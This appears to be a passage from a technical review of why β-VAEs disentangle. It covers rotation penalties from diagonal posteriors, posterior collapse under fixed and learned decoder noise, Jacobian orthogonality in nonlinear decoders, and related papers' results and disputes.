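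The proof rests on a standard identity. For each image, the loss of a variational autoencoder equals −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the decoder and the prior together give the image, plus the KL divergence from the encoder's posterior to the true posterior p(z|x) that the decoder implies. Turning the code leaves the first term unchanged. The second term is zero if the encoder can match the true posterior. In the linear model, the true posterior is a Gaussian with the same precision matrix for every image,

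P = I + WᵀW/τ.

If the code is aligned with the principal directions, P is diagonal, with entries λ/τ. Rotating the code gives P nonzero off-diagonal entries, so the code's dimensions are correlated in the true posterior and a diagonal posterior cannot match it.

For a diagonal posterior with the right mean and variances d₁, …, dₖ, the divergence is

½ ( Σᵢ dᵢPᵢᵢ − Σᵢ ln dᵢ − ln det P − k ).

Each dᵢ appears in only two terms, and the best choice is dᵢ = 1/Pᵢᵢ. Substituting it leaves

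½ ( Σᵢ ln Pᵢᵢ − ln det P ).

This penalty for a rotated code is never negative, and it is zero only when the precision matrix P is diagonal. Both facts follow from Hadamard's inequality, by which the product of a precision matrix's diagonal entries is at least its determinant, with equality only when the matrix is diagonal. Margossian and Saul (2023) proved the general result for fitting a diagonal Gaussian to any other Gaussian in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*. They also showed that the fitted Gaussian never overestimates the variance of any coordinate, and underestimates at least one whenever the true Gaussian has correlations.

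### The price of turning the code

In the example at β = 1, the aligned code has precisions 8 and 2. A turn of 45 degrees changes the precision matrix to

P = [ 5 3 ; 3 5 ],

with 5 on the diagonal and 3 off it. The determinant is still 16, but the product of the diagonal entries has risen from 16 to 25. The turn therefore costs ½ ln(25/16), or 0.22 nats.

Turning the code worsens both the rate and the reconstruction. In the turned code, each coordinate of the true posterior has a variance of 0.31, but the best diagonal posterior has a variance of only 0.2. The encoder therefore sends more precision than the decoder can fully use, which raises the rate from 1.39 to 1.50 nats. The noise in the two coordinates is also independent when it should be negatively correlated, so it no longer partly cancels in the image. This raises the total squared error from 1.00 to 1.11.

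Small turns cost very little. At 10 degrees, the cost is 0.03 nats. The cost also depends on how different the variances are. For two directions that both stay in the code, a turn of 45 degrees costs

ln( (λ₁ + λ₂) / (2√(λ₁λ₂)) ),

the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the variances. For variances of 4 and 4, the cost is zero: the precision matrix is 8 times the identity, and it stays so at every angle. For variances of 1.1 and 1, it is about 0.001 nats, which noisy training could easily fail to detect.

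The product βσ² does not appear in this formula, so raising it does not make the turned code any worse relative to the rate, as long as both directions remain above the threshold. In the original objective, before dividing by β, the penalty for the turn grows in proportion to β, but so does the penalty for every other nat. The linear model therefore gives no reason to expect better alignment at β = 4 than at β = 1 if the code keeps the same directions.

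Alignment still matters after one direction has dropped out. At β = 3, the true precisions are 2.67 and 1. Spreading the remaining factor equally over both coordinates adds a penalty of 0.12 nats compared with encoding it in one coordinate and leaving the other as pure noise. The rule that separates two factors therefore also discourages encoding one factor in two coordinates.

Because the global minimum might be hard to reach, Lucas and colleagues also examined the rest of the loss surface. They proved that the linear variational autoencoder has no local optima beyond those of probabilistic PCA. At any stationary point where the code is rotated away from the principal directions, a small rotation towards them improves the objective, so training can leave that point. The proof covers an encoder with a single linear layer and may not hold for a nonlinear encoder, even with a linear decoder.

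*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) derives the same threshold and noise levels for any β, but its theorem leaves the rotation of the code arbitrary, which cannot be right when the coordinates have different noise levels. The loss contains the term Tr(UΣUᵀ), where U is the decoder matrix and Σ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, and rotating U changes this term unless all the noise variances are equal. The 0.22-nat increase in loss in the example is a counterexample. This error does not affect the paper's formulas for the threshold and the rate.

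If the noise has the same fixed level in every coordinate, the objective does not determine the rotation. Separate coordinates therefore require a diagonal posterior whose noise levels the encoder can set individually. This also helps to explain a disagreement about collapse. Wang and Ziyin concluded that learnable noise in the code is not a cause of collapse, since the threshold is the same when the noise is fixed at the level of the prior. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves that with fixed noise, collapse may not happen even when the encoder matrix has low rank, and counts learnable noise among the causes. The first result concerns whether the code keeps a direction of the data, which depends on the data's variance in that direction. The second concerns whether a particular coordinate becomes pure noise, which also depends on whether gathering the information into few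 coordinates lowers the loss.

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) tested the role of the diagonal posterior by removing it. The data were points from a square with two independent coordinates, mapped linearly into three dimensions. On a score adapted from MIG, the β-VAE reached 0.99, while a version with an unrestricted covariance matrix and a plain autoencoder both reached 0.71 and varied widely between runs. The difference agrees with the proof, though 0.71 is a high score for codes without preferred axes, and with only two factors a code can come close to the right axes by chance. The paper also extends the argument to curved decoders by treating them as linear near each code.

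### When are the principal directions the factors?

The loss depends on the data only through their covariance matrix, and the derivation does not involve factors. The model must therefore return the same code for any two data sets with the same covariance.

Consider data with two measurements, and two independent factors, a and b, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first data set, the measurements are 2a and b. Their variances are 4 and 1, and they are uncorrelated. The principal directions are the factors, and the model recovers them. In the second data set, the measurements are

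√2 (a + b) and (a − b)/√2.

These also have variances 4 and 1 and no correlation, so the model learns exactly the same code, but one coordinate now carries a + b and the other carries a − b. If the factors are Gaussian and βσ² is 0.5, the first coordinate carries 0.29 nats about each factor and the second carries 0.14. MIG is based on the gap between the best and second-best coordinates for each factor. That gap is only 0.14 nats for either factor here, compared with 1.04 nats for a and 0.35 nats for b in the first data set. The loss is as low as before, and more training would not help.

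A linear β-VAE finds the factors only if their effects on the data are orthogonal and differ in strength. The factors in the second data set meet neither condition, because the effects of changing a and changing b have a cosine of 0.6 and are equally strong. For small changes to the white shape, the first condition means that the change in the image caused by a shift must have a zero dot product with the change caused by resizing. A symmetric shape in the middle of its range satisfies this. A shift brightens one edge and darkens the other, whereas growth brightens both, so the overlaps at the two edges cancel.

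Even when the conditions hold, they depend on how the data are measured. Doubling the contrast in the left half of every image would change the principal directions but not the factors. Rolínek and colleagues similarly conclude from their own theory that variational autoencoders use differences in variance to form the code, which does not directly encourage independent factors. They see this as a reason later methods added a separate term for independence.

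The decoder's target also affects which directions the code keeps. Wang and Ziyin solved a more general model in which the decoder predicts a second variable y from the code of x. In this model, the threshold applies to the variance of y that x can predict linearly. The code drops a direction in which x varies strongly if it does not help to predict y, and keeps a weak direction if y depends on it strongly. Someone who knows which properties matter can therefore influence which directions the code keeps by choosing y.

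### What a higher price removes

With fixed noise, raising β removes directions from the code one at a time, starting with the smallest variance. In the example with variances 4 and 1 and σ² = 0.5, the second direction vanishes at β = 2 and the first at β = 8. Each direction's rate declines smoothly to zero before the direction vanishes. Sikka and colleagues proved that, for any decoder, neither the rate nor the average log-probability of the reconstructions at the optimum can increase as β rises.

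The linear thresholds also predict some results of nonlinear models. Wang and Ziyin trained models with a five-coordinate code on handwritten digits, using neural networks with one or more hidden layers of 2,048 units and a noise variance of 1. From the five largest variances in the data, they predicted that the code would lose directions at β = 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. The code collapsed completely at about β = 5. As β passed the lower thresholds, the generated digits became blurrier and less varied.

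Lucas and colleagues held β at 1 and varied the noise variance in a nonlinear model with 200 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. About 90% of the coordinates collapsed at a noise variance of 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1, and none at 0.01. In a Gaussian model, the noise variance and β act through their product, so these results are also evidence about β.

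In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that for Gaussian decoders of any form, the whole code collapses once the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance in the data. They trained nonlinear networks on eight-dimensional Gaussian data with a largest variance of 1, and the rate reached zero when the noise variance reached 1. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the largest variance after preprocessing was 22.15, and a β-VAE with a noise variance of 1 lost all its information when β reached about the same value.

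Their argument is about whether a small change away from the collapsed state improves the objective. Even when no small change does, a nonlinear decoder can have a better solution far from that state. Suppose a white square appears with equal probability at one of 100 non-overlapping positions, and its squared pixel values add up to 1. No direction in pixel space then has a variance above 0.01, so a linear model with βσ² = 0.02 keeps no information. But the position contains only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and a nonlinear decoder that receives it can remove a squared error of 0.99. At this βσ², that reduction is enough to offset 24.8 nats of rate, well above the 4.6 nats plus the extra rate from fitting 100 positions to a Gaussian prior. The largest variance is therefore a good guide for Gaussian-like data, but it can greatly underestimate the βσ² at which a nonlinear model loses a factor such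 as position.

A nonlinear model can also get stuck in the collapsed state even when a better solution exists. *The Usual Suspects?* (2019) proves that with a linear decoder every local minimum gives the best linear approximation to the data, whereas an arbitrarily small nonlinearity can create a bad minimum in which the code has collapsed. In such a case, collapse results from a failure of training rather than from the penalty on information.

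### A decoder that learns its own noise

So far the noise variance has been fixed. When the decoder learns it, β has a very different effect. In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) analysed a linear model whose decoder learns a full noise covariance matrix. They proved that for every β above 1, their training updates drive the code to carry no information.

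One dimension is enough to see why. Let the data have variance λ and entropy H, and let the code carry I nats about them. The best linear decoder then leaves a squared error of λe^(−2I). If the decoder sets its noise variance to exactly this error, the average of −ln p(x|z) is H − I. Each nat in the code lowers it by exactly one nat, however many nats the code already has. At best the rate equals I, so the loss is

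H − I + βI = H + (β − 1) I.

The loss is lowest at I = 0 when β is above 1, and is the same for every amount of information when β = 1. A decoder that can represent any distribution leads to the same result, and a linear decoder with freely learned noise can represent any Gaussian distribution.

With fixed noise, by contrast, the first nat raises the expected log-probability by λ/(2σ²) times (1 − e^(−2)), and each later nat raises it by less. The code therefore settles where the marginal gain per nat equals β. If the decoder learns its noise variance, there is no such point, because the decoder increases the variance when the code is poor, and large errors then lower the log-probability less.

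The proof by Vu and colleagues follows the training updates. In one dimension, let b be the encoder's gain (the factor by which it multiplies the data) and s² its noise variance. Finding the best decoder for this encoder, and then the best encoder for that decoder, divides the ratio b/s² by β. If β is greater than 1, repeating these two steps drives the ratio to zero, and because s² can never exceed 1, the gain must go to zero as well. With β = 2, ten rounds divide the ratio by 1,024. With β = 1.01, it takes about 70 rounds to halve.

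Many implementations choose an option between these two and learn a single noise variance that all pixels share. Wang and Ziyin solved this case too. When the decoder reconstructs its input, the code collapses completely once β reaches the ratio of the largest variance in the data to the average variance over all dimensions. For variances of 4 and 1, the average is 2.5 and the ratio is 1.6. Directions that vary little keep the shared noise variance low, which helps protect the code from collapse. In images with thousands of pixels and a few dominant directions, the ratio can be far above 1. If all directions have the same variance, the ratio is 1, so even an ordinary variational autoencoder, which has β = 1, can collapse.

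| Decoder noise | Prices above 1 that keep both directions | Prices above 1 that keep only the larger | Prices above 1 that keep nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at σ² = 0.5 | below 2 | from 2 to below 8 | 8 and above |
| One learned variance | none | below 1.6 | 1.6 and above |
| Full learned covariance | none | none | all |

The table uses two-dimensional data with variances 4 and 1. It shows that saying "β = 4 is too high" is meaningless unless the form of the decoder's noise is specified. It also qualifies Lucas and colleagues' proposal to learn the noise variance so that the code does not lose directions. At β = 1, this works in many linear cases because the learned variance settles at the average variance of the directions left out. In their nonlinear models, it worked only partly. When the noise variance started at 10, it fell to 1.32, but 74% of the coordinates remained collapsed.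 When it started at 0.01, it rose to 1.19, and 23% collapsed. The final variances are close, so the difference in the codes must come largely from the path of training.

Vu and colleagues checked their theorem on simulated data with 100 measurements, 5 factors and a code of 10 coordinates. They ran 50 trials with random starting values at each setting, once with the exact updates from the proof and once with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. With both methods, the code abruptly lost its information when β rose above 1.

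### Why the scores fall too

A code without information gets a disentanglement score of zero, even though none of its coordinates mixes two factors. For each factor, the gap that MIG measures cannot exceed the information that the best coordinate carries about it. For continuous factors, the separated attribute predictability score (SAP) averages a similar gap over the factors, the difference between the highest and second-highest squared correlations of a coordinate with the factor. This gap cannot exceed the highest squared correlation. In the Gaussian case, the information between a coordinate and a factor is −½ ln(1 − S), where S is their squared correlation, so S is zero when the information is zero. Vu and colleagues point out that both scores must therefore go to zero when the encoder's gain does.

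The scores also fall well before the code is empty. In the example with fixed noise, if the two principal directions are the factors, each remaining coordinate responds to only one factor at every β, and its squared correlation with that factor is 1 − βσ²/λ. At β = 1, the squared correlations are 0.875 and 0.5, which gives a SAP score of 0.69. At β = 3, the code has lost the second factor and the score is 0.31. At β = 6, the score is 0.13. The axes stay aligned with the factors throughout, and only the amount of information changes. So a researcher cannot tell from a low score at high β whether the code mixes factors or has lost them. Reporting the rate, or the information about each factor, alongside the score would resolve the ambiguity.

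Vu and colleagues then trained convolutional networks with 15 code coordinates on dSprites, Shapes3D and photographs from MPI3D, using values of β from 1 to 256 and ten random starts. On all three data sets, SAP and MIG were highest at intermediate values of β and fell at high ones. The fall was steepest on the photographs, but still more gradual than in the linear simulations, where everything disappeared just above β = 1.

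The paper presents the theorem as the explanation for this decline, but the networks do not meet its main assumption. Their decoders give a separate probability for each pixel and have no noise covariance to learn. They cannot absorb a missing factor into correlated noise, so encoding that factor can still improve the objective when β is well above 1. The fixed-noise model, in which factors weaken and drop out one after another, matches the gradual decline more closely. Neither version of the linear model explains why the scores rise at lower values of β. With fixed noise, the best code is aligned at every β for which it keeps the factors, and its SAP score can only fall as β increases. The improvement between β = 1 and the peak must therefore have another cause, such as the curvature of the decoder or the course of training.

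### Adding a reconstruction penalty

The remedy that Vu and colleagues propose is to add the squared reconstruction error to the β-VAE objective with a weight of its own. They write the weight as λ and call the model the λβ-VAE. Because λ already stands for a variance, the weight is κ in the formulas below. In one dimension with learned noise, the loss becomes

H + (β − 1) I + κλe^(−2I).

The new term brings back diminishing returns. Setting the derivative to zero gives

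I = ½ ln( 2κλ / (β − 1) ),

provided that 2κλ is greater than β − 1. Otherwise the code is still empty. The formula has the same form as the rate in the fixed-noise model, with (β − 1)/(2κ) in place of βσ². At β = 32, for instance, a direction of variance 4 survives if κ is above 3.9, and one of variance 1 needs a κ above 15.5. In their linear simulations, positive weights preserved the link between code and factors at prices up to 32.

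The deep networks trained as ordinary β-VAEs for 150,000 steps, then for another 50,000 with the penalty added, at weights from 0 to 32. When β was high, the penalty improved the reconstructions and reduced the drop in SAP and MIG. Because the penalty was added after the code had lost information, the experiment tests whether that information can return, and to a considerable extent it did.

It is less clear whether the second weight, κ, does anything that a lower β would not. With fixed Gaussian noise, it does not. The squared error already has a weight of 1/(2σ²), and the penalty raises this to 1/(2σ²) + κ, which has the same effect on the optimal code as lowering β. For σ² = 0.5, a model with β = 8 and κ = 3 has the same optimal code as one with β = 2 and no penalty. When the decoder learns its noise, the code is empty at every β above 1 without the penalty, so the penalty does something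 that no such β can. The networks in the image experiments are closer to the fixed-noise case. For them, an improvement over an ordinary β-VAE at the same high β does not show that the penalty is better than lowering β. That requires comparing the λβ-VAE with the best ordinary β-VAE at any β.

The penalty also does not determine the axes, because rotating the code and its noise together leaves the squared error unchanged. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a code may keep its information and still not align with the true factors.

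## Does the argument hold for a nonlinear decoder?

A smooth decoder is almost linear near any one code, so the linear result still applies if the noise in the code is small. Training then favours a decoder in which small changes to different coordinates alter the image in orthogonal directions. The preferred directions can differ between regions of the code space. Statistical independence requires a further condition.

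### The decoder around one code

Let g(z) be the mean image that the decoder returns, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every pixel, and let μ be the mean code for an image x. For a small displacement δ,

g(μ + δ) ≈ g(μ) + Jδ,

where J is the decoder's Jacobian at μ. Column j of this matrix, Jⱼ, is the change in the image per unit of coordinate j. If the noise in the code has covariance Σ, the expected squared error is about

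‖x − g(μ)‖² + Tr(JᵀJΣ),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing the loss by β, as in the linear case, and writing τ for βσ², leaves these terms that depend on the noise:

½ ( Tr(PΣ) − ln det Σ ), with P = I + JᵀJ/τ.

A posterior of any orientation does best with a precision matrix equal to P. The diagonal entries of P are 1 + ‖Jⱼ‖²/τ, and the off-diagonal entries are the dot products of different columns, divided by τ. A diagonal posterior can match only the diagonal entries. The penalty is the one for a turned code in the linear model, with J in place of the decoder matrix:

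½ ( Σⱼ ln Pⱼⱼ − ln det P ).

It is zero only when the columns of J are orthogonal.

In the linear model, one rotation of the code removes the penalty for every image. A nonlinear decoder's Jacobian J changes with the code, so the best rotation may change too, and the rotated matrices may not be the Jacobian of any single function. For example, a decoder that copies a two-dimensional code has the identity matrix as its Jacobian everywhere. Rotating that matrix by an angle that varies with the code doesn't give the Jacobian of any decoder, because a map whose Jacobian is a rotation everywhere must turn the whole plane by the same angle. The penalty therefore favours orthogonal columns in J, but it can't guarantee that the trained decoder has them.

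### Removing the diagonal restriction

Rolínek and colleagues proved a version of this for nonlinear decoders. They held the reconstructions from the mean codes and the total information cost fixed, then chose the noise levels and the orientation of the code at each image to minimise the error caused by the noise. They minimised the sum of the logarithms of the errors, and showed that every local minimum is a global one at which all the Jacobians have orthogonal columns. For a single image, the result also holds without the logarithm. However, the theorem assumes that the orientation can be chosen freely at each image, and the rotation example shows that this is not generally possible.

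The reason is the same as in the linear model, and two coordinates are enough to show it geometrically. For a fixed information cost, the smallest possible error is proportional to the product of the two columns' lengths. Rotating the code does not change the area of the parallelogram that the columns span, so this product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. In an example from Rolínek and colleagues, rotating the code 45 degrees from a position where the columns are nearly perpendicular more than doubles the error.

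Rolínek and colleagues measured alignment in trained networks using the singular value decomposition of J. It finds perpendicular directions in the code that the decoder maps to perpendicular changes in the image. Their measure, the distance to orthogonality, is zero when these directions are the coordinate axes. The table gives average distances, followed in brackets by their disentanglement score (adapted from MIG) where the factors were known.

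| Data | β-VAE | Ordinary VAE | Plain autoencoder | β-VAE with unrestricted covariance | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.76 (0.33) | 1.08 (0.21) | 1.62 (0.09) | 1.73 (0.12) | 1.86 |
| Square, curved into six dimensions | 0.18 (0.73) | – | 0.54 (0.59) | 0.55 (0.42) | 0.89 |
| Handwritten digits | – | 1.59 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 2.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | 1.36 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.11 |

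The most informative comparison is with a β-VAE whose covariance matrix is unrestricted. This model has noise and a penalty on information, but its alignment on dSprites is close to that of a random decoder. Noise and compression therefore do not align the code without the diagonal restriction. Across repeated runs of one β-VAE on dSprites, better-aligned decoders had higher disentanglement scores.

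The alignment is far from perfect. Rotating two coordinates by 31 degrees, with all the others aligned, would give a distance of 0.76. But the measure may exaggerate the misalignment of pairs such as horizontal and vertical position. If two columns are perpendicular and equally long, any rotation of the two axes is a valid set of singular directions, so the calculation can return a rotated pair even when the decoder meets the orthogonality condition.

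### Other posteriors and other pixel noise

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, extended the formula to other kinds of pixel noise and to posteriors with other restrictions. In their version the precision matrix is

P = I + JᵀAJ/β,

where A describes how sharply the log-probability of the image curves when the decoder's outputs change. Gaussian noise gives A = I/σ², which returns the earlier formula. If the noise is independent in each pixel, A is diagonal, and the columns should be orthogonal after weighting each pixel by its entry in A.

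For black-and-white images, Kumar and Poole take the probability of white as the output and find that the weights approach 1 as the decoder fits the pixels better. Their calculation ignores the bend in the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that usually turns the network's last values into probabilities. If we instead treat the values before the sigmoid as the outputs, the weight of a pixel is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of white. Pixels with p near 0 or 1 then have almost no weight. For the white shape, orthogonality would depend mainly on the pixels along its edge, where p is further from 0 and 1.

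If an encoder's covariance is restricted to be block-diagonal, its noise can be correlated within small groups of coordinates but not between groups. The formula then predicts that JᵀJ has the same blocks. Kumar and Poole trained such models on handwritten digits, with blocks of two or three coordinates, and compared the two matrices for a few test images. The matrices were close in many cases. Because the researchers chose the blocks and JᵀJ tended to match them, this is good evidence that the form of the posterior shapes the decoder. However, they compared the matrices by eye and gave no average measure of the agreement.

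They also proved a uniqueness result that does not rely on the expansion around one code. Suppose that every mixing of the coordinates that preserves the prior takes the posterior out of the allowed family, and that the best posterior is unique when the family is enlarged to include these mixed posteriors. Then mixing the coordinates of the best model strictly lowers the objective. For diagonal Gaussian posteriors, the only rotations that avoid this decrease are those that mix coordinates with equal noise, as in the linear model.

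Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Embrace the Gap* that a unique answer need not be the true one. Kumar and Poole fitted small models to two-dimensional data whose two true coordinates had effects of length 2 and 1, in random directions. With a diagonal posterior, the runs that reached better objective values converged on one orientation. In the linear case, if the two effects are 60 degrees apart, the model prefers an orientation 17 degrees away from the true coordinates.

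### The limit of small decoder noise

Reizinger and colleagues studied what happens as the decoder's noise variance goes to zero. In this limit the 1 in each diagonal entry of P no longer matters, τ cancels, and the penalty becomes

c = Σⱼ ln ‖Jⱼ‖ − ½ ln det(JᵀJ).

For two columns at an angle α, c = −ln sin α. Columns 60 degrees apart therefore lower the objective by 0.14 nats, whatever their lengths and however small the noise. As the noise disappears, a variational autoencoder's objective tends to ln p(x) − c, so the model does not turn into a plain maximum-likelihood model. Earlier work had argued that it does.

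The penalty c was already known from independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021. They assumed that each factor influences the data in a way unrelated to how the others do, and expressed this as orthogonal columns of the true Jacobian. "Independent" refers to these mechanisms and doesn't require the factors themselves to be statistically independent, which is a separate assumption about the prior.

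The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues assumes an encoder flexible enough to find the best posterior for every input. It also assumes a smooth, invertible decoder and a code with as many dimensions as the data, so it does not cover a decoder that turns ten numbers into 4,096 pixels. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, disputes the proof. One step applies the triangle inequality to squared lengths, for which it does not hold, as Allen's counterexample shows. Another step drops a term that bounds the decoder's higher derivatives, although the theorem does assume bounded second derivatives. The formula for the limit agrees with the second-order expansion and with the exact linear solution, so the dispute mainly concerns the proof and its error bound.

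The numerical tests support the formula. Reizinger and colleagues fixed a decoder with non-orthogonal columns, trained only the encoder, and lowered the decoder's noise variance from 0.1 to 0.00001. The objective approached ln p(x) − c, not ln p(x). In networks where the decoder was trained too, the posterior variances shrank in proportion to this noise variance, as predicted. The mean codes also approached the inverse of the decoder, but not quite at the predicted rate.

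They then tested whether orthogonality helps recover the factors. They generated data by passing three factors through a curved map with orthogonal columns. As the decoder noise fell, c fell and the correlation between the learned coordinates and the true factors rose. The correlation dropped when they added a linear map that made the true columns non-orthogonal. On images of a sprite that varied in position, size and colour, the best model, with β at 1, reached correlations of 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.989 for vertical position, 0.933 for size and 0.989 for colour.

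These models also had the advantage of priors that were the same kinds of distribution as the true factors had, uniform in the first experiment and Beta in the second. Rotation changes a uniform prior but not a standard Gaussian, so the prior itself could help to choose the axes. The researchers also left out the shape and rotation factors, which can cause problems. The high correlations therefore cannot be credited to the diagonal posterior alone, although the drop after the extra linear map is hard to explain without it. By contrast, Zietlow, Rolinek and Martius (2021) found data on which VAE-based methods fail to disentangle the factors while a non-variational method does as well as before.

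In *Why Do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024) aim to explain how orthogonality promotes disentanglement in the nonlinear models used in practice, and they report experiments that agree with their theory. They describe earlier experimental tests of the orthogonality hypothesis as limited to linear models, but Rolínek and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. Allen says that Bhowal and colleagues' analysis considers linear and nonlinear parts of the encoder and decoder, and that this division is not well defined.

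### From orthogonal columns to independent components

Orthogonality is a geometric property of the directions in which the image changes, and it doesn't determine how probable the images are. Allen, in work that first appeared in 2024 as *Unpicking Data at the Seams*, examines what else the decoder needs for its coordinates to correspond to statistically independent components of the data.

Suppose the prior is a product of one-dimensional densities pⱼ(zⱼ), and let sⱼ(z) be the singular values of J, the factors by which the decoder stretches its singular directions. The set of images that the decoder can produce forms a surface in pixel space. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of images on this surface is

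p₁(z₁)/s₁(z) × p₂(z₂)/s₂(z) × … .

If the columns of J are orthogonal, sⱼ is the length of column j, and each fraction is the density along the curve that the image follows when only coordinate j changes. Allen calls these curves seams. The density along one seam can still depend on the other coordinates, because they may affect sⱼ. Allen therefore requires two conditions:

- the columns of J are orthogonal at almost every code;
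- the length of each column depends only on its own coordinate.

Allen proves that both conditions hold if and only if the density splits into independent components, one for each coordinate. Both conditions describe the decoder's geometry, and the second is needed to get from that geometry to statistical independence. An independent prior does not guarantee the split, because it makes the coordinates of the code independent whatever the decoder does. Allen's result concerns distances along the surface of images.

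If the shape is symmetric, the running example meets the first condition, because shifting the shape and enlarging it change the image in orthogonal directions. But it fails the second. A one-pixel sideways shift changes 20 pixels for a square 10 pixels wide and 40 pixels for a square 20 pixels wide, so doubling the size makes the column for position √2 times as long. A code with separate coordinates for position and size therefore fails Allen's definition, although most researchers would call it disentangled.

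Together, the two conditions are generally restrictive. If they hold, one can rescale each coordinate separately so that a unit step always moves the image by a unit distance, as Allen does in his proof that the components are unique. The surface of images then has the geometry of a flat sheet, so it can bend through pixel space like rolled paper but cannot curve like a sphere.

Allen also replaces the approximate formula for the posterior with an exact one. For Gaussian pixel noise and the best Gaussian posterior,

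Σ⁻¹ = I + E[ JᵀJ − Σₗ (xₗ − gₗ(z)) Hₗ ] / (βσ²),

where E averages over the noise in the code, l runs over the decoder's outputs, and Hₗ contains the second derivatives of output l. The approximation used J at the mean code only and left out the second term. If the posterior must be diagonal, the exact formula fixes only its diagonal entries. The off-diagonal entries on the right may still differ from zero, and training has to reduce them by changing the decoder.

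Allen derives his two conditions from this formula by assuming that each term inside the average is diagonal at every code near the mean. But the formula constrains only the sum of the two terms, averaged over the noise, so off-diagonal entries can cancel. For a well-reconstructed image, the error xₗ − gₗ(z) is to first order proportional to the displacement from the mean code. Positive and negative displacements are equally likely, so the second term averages to zero at that order, whatever the second derivatives are. A diagonal posterior therefore directly pushes the columns toward orthogonality, but has little effect on their lengths when the noise is small. The same holds in the limit of Reizinger and colleagues, because the penalty c does not depend on whether one coordinate changes the length of another's column.

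The experiments support the same conclusion. Allen trained ten-coordinate models on dSprites, with five runs per setting. With diagonal posteriors, MIG and the diagonality of the derivative terms generally rose with β, but with unrestricted posteriors there was no clear trend. The JᵀJ term was more clearly diagonal than the second-derivative term. On photographs of faces, JᵀJ was visibly diagonal for the coordinates in use, but the second-derivative term showed little structure. Allen suspects that estimating it for such complex data takes more samples. The evidence is therefore considerably better for orthogonal columns than for independent components.

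### How far the linear approximation has to reach

The weight β determines how much of the decoder's input space the noise spans. When a coordinate has a strong effect on the image, its noise has a standard deviation of about √(βσ²)/‖Jⱼ‖. A change of one standard deviation therefore moves the image by about √(βσ²) for any such coordinate. The argument for orthogonal columns applies if the decoder is almost linear over this distance, which doubles when β quadruples.

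A decoder that traces a circle of radius 10 as its single coordinate changes shows how the approximation gets worse as β increases. Its Jacobian has length 10 everywhere, and σ² is 1. At β = 1, the approximate formula gives a noise level of 0.10, and the linear estimate of the error this noise causes is only 0.25% too high. At β = 100, the approximate formula gives a noise level of 0.71, and the linear estimate is 13% too high. The exact formula, which accounts for the curve, gives a noise level of 0.76 at β = 100.

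Kumar and Poole tested the approximation on digits by comparing the β-VAE objective with two versions that replace the noise with terms in J. The values were close over a wide range of β, but the gap widened as β grew. A model trained on faces with a simplified, noise-free version of the objective generated images of similar quality to a β-VAE's. Their formula omits the decoder's second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in piecewise linear networks. The slope of such a network can still change where two pieces meet, so the approximation can fail if the noise spans several pieces.

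A higher penalty on information thus weakens the mathematical argument, yet it improved the alignment in experiments on dSprites by Allen and by Rolínek and colleagues. Allen's explanation is that wider noise applies the pressure for orthogonality over more of the code, including gaps between the training images, and makes the posteriors of neighbouring images overlap, so the decoder must satisfy the constraints of several images at once. With little noise, the pressure might act only in small, disconnected regions.

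This could help explain why disentanglement scores rise with β at first, which the linear model does not explain. But the experiments do not isolate the effect of the noise's width. On the face photographs, a higher β also left fewer coordinates in use, which can itself improve a score. Reizinger and colleagues found the opposite trend on curved data with three factors, where recovery was better at lower decoder noise, which acts like a lower β. In that experiment, the code had no spare coordinates, and the decoder had to match a smooth map with no observation noise.

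Allen also tried lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites. The final model reconstructed images sharply and separated the factors well, while models trained at a constant β did only one of the two. This fits the idea that wide noise determines the axes early in training and narrower noise adds detail later, but it does not show that overlapping posteriors are the cause.

### Directions that turn from place to place

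Even a decoder whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns everywhere may have no coordinate with a fixed meaning. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) develops a local theory of disentanglement. The theory needs a probability density for the data and a metric, which is a rule for measuring small distances and can come from a pretrained encoder. It describes the points around a chosen data point by the direction and length of the shortest path to them. It then rotates these coordinates so that the log-density has no mixed second derivatives at the chosen point.

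The matrix that the method diagonalises is

∇² ln ρ − ⅓ Ric,

where ρ is the density relative to the metric's own volume, ∇² contains its second derivatives, and Ric is the Ricci curvature, which measures how volumes differ from those in flat space. Curvature can therefore create dependence between local coordinates even where ρ is uniform. On a flat surface, as under Allen's two conditions, the correction vanishes. The remaining term is the matrix that Allen uses to prove that the seams are unique, if both use the same metric.

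Cunningham's condition is necessary but not sufficient for independence near the chosen point. Even when it holds, the coordinates may be dependent in every neighbourhood of that point. In simulations with about 32 factors on four kinds of surface, the method recovered the factors with a correlation of 1.00, while FastICA, a standard linear method, ranged from 0.38 to 0.99 depending on how the data were represented. The simulations gave the method the correct metric, density and base point, and generated the data with the same shortest-path construction that the method uses, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show that the method works on real encoders. The method requires too much computation for typical pretrained models. The theory also does not explain a bottleneck's effect, because it includes neither noise in the code nor a penalty on information. It does distinguish local independence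 from a meaning that holds across the whole data set, which Cunningham does not claim to provide.

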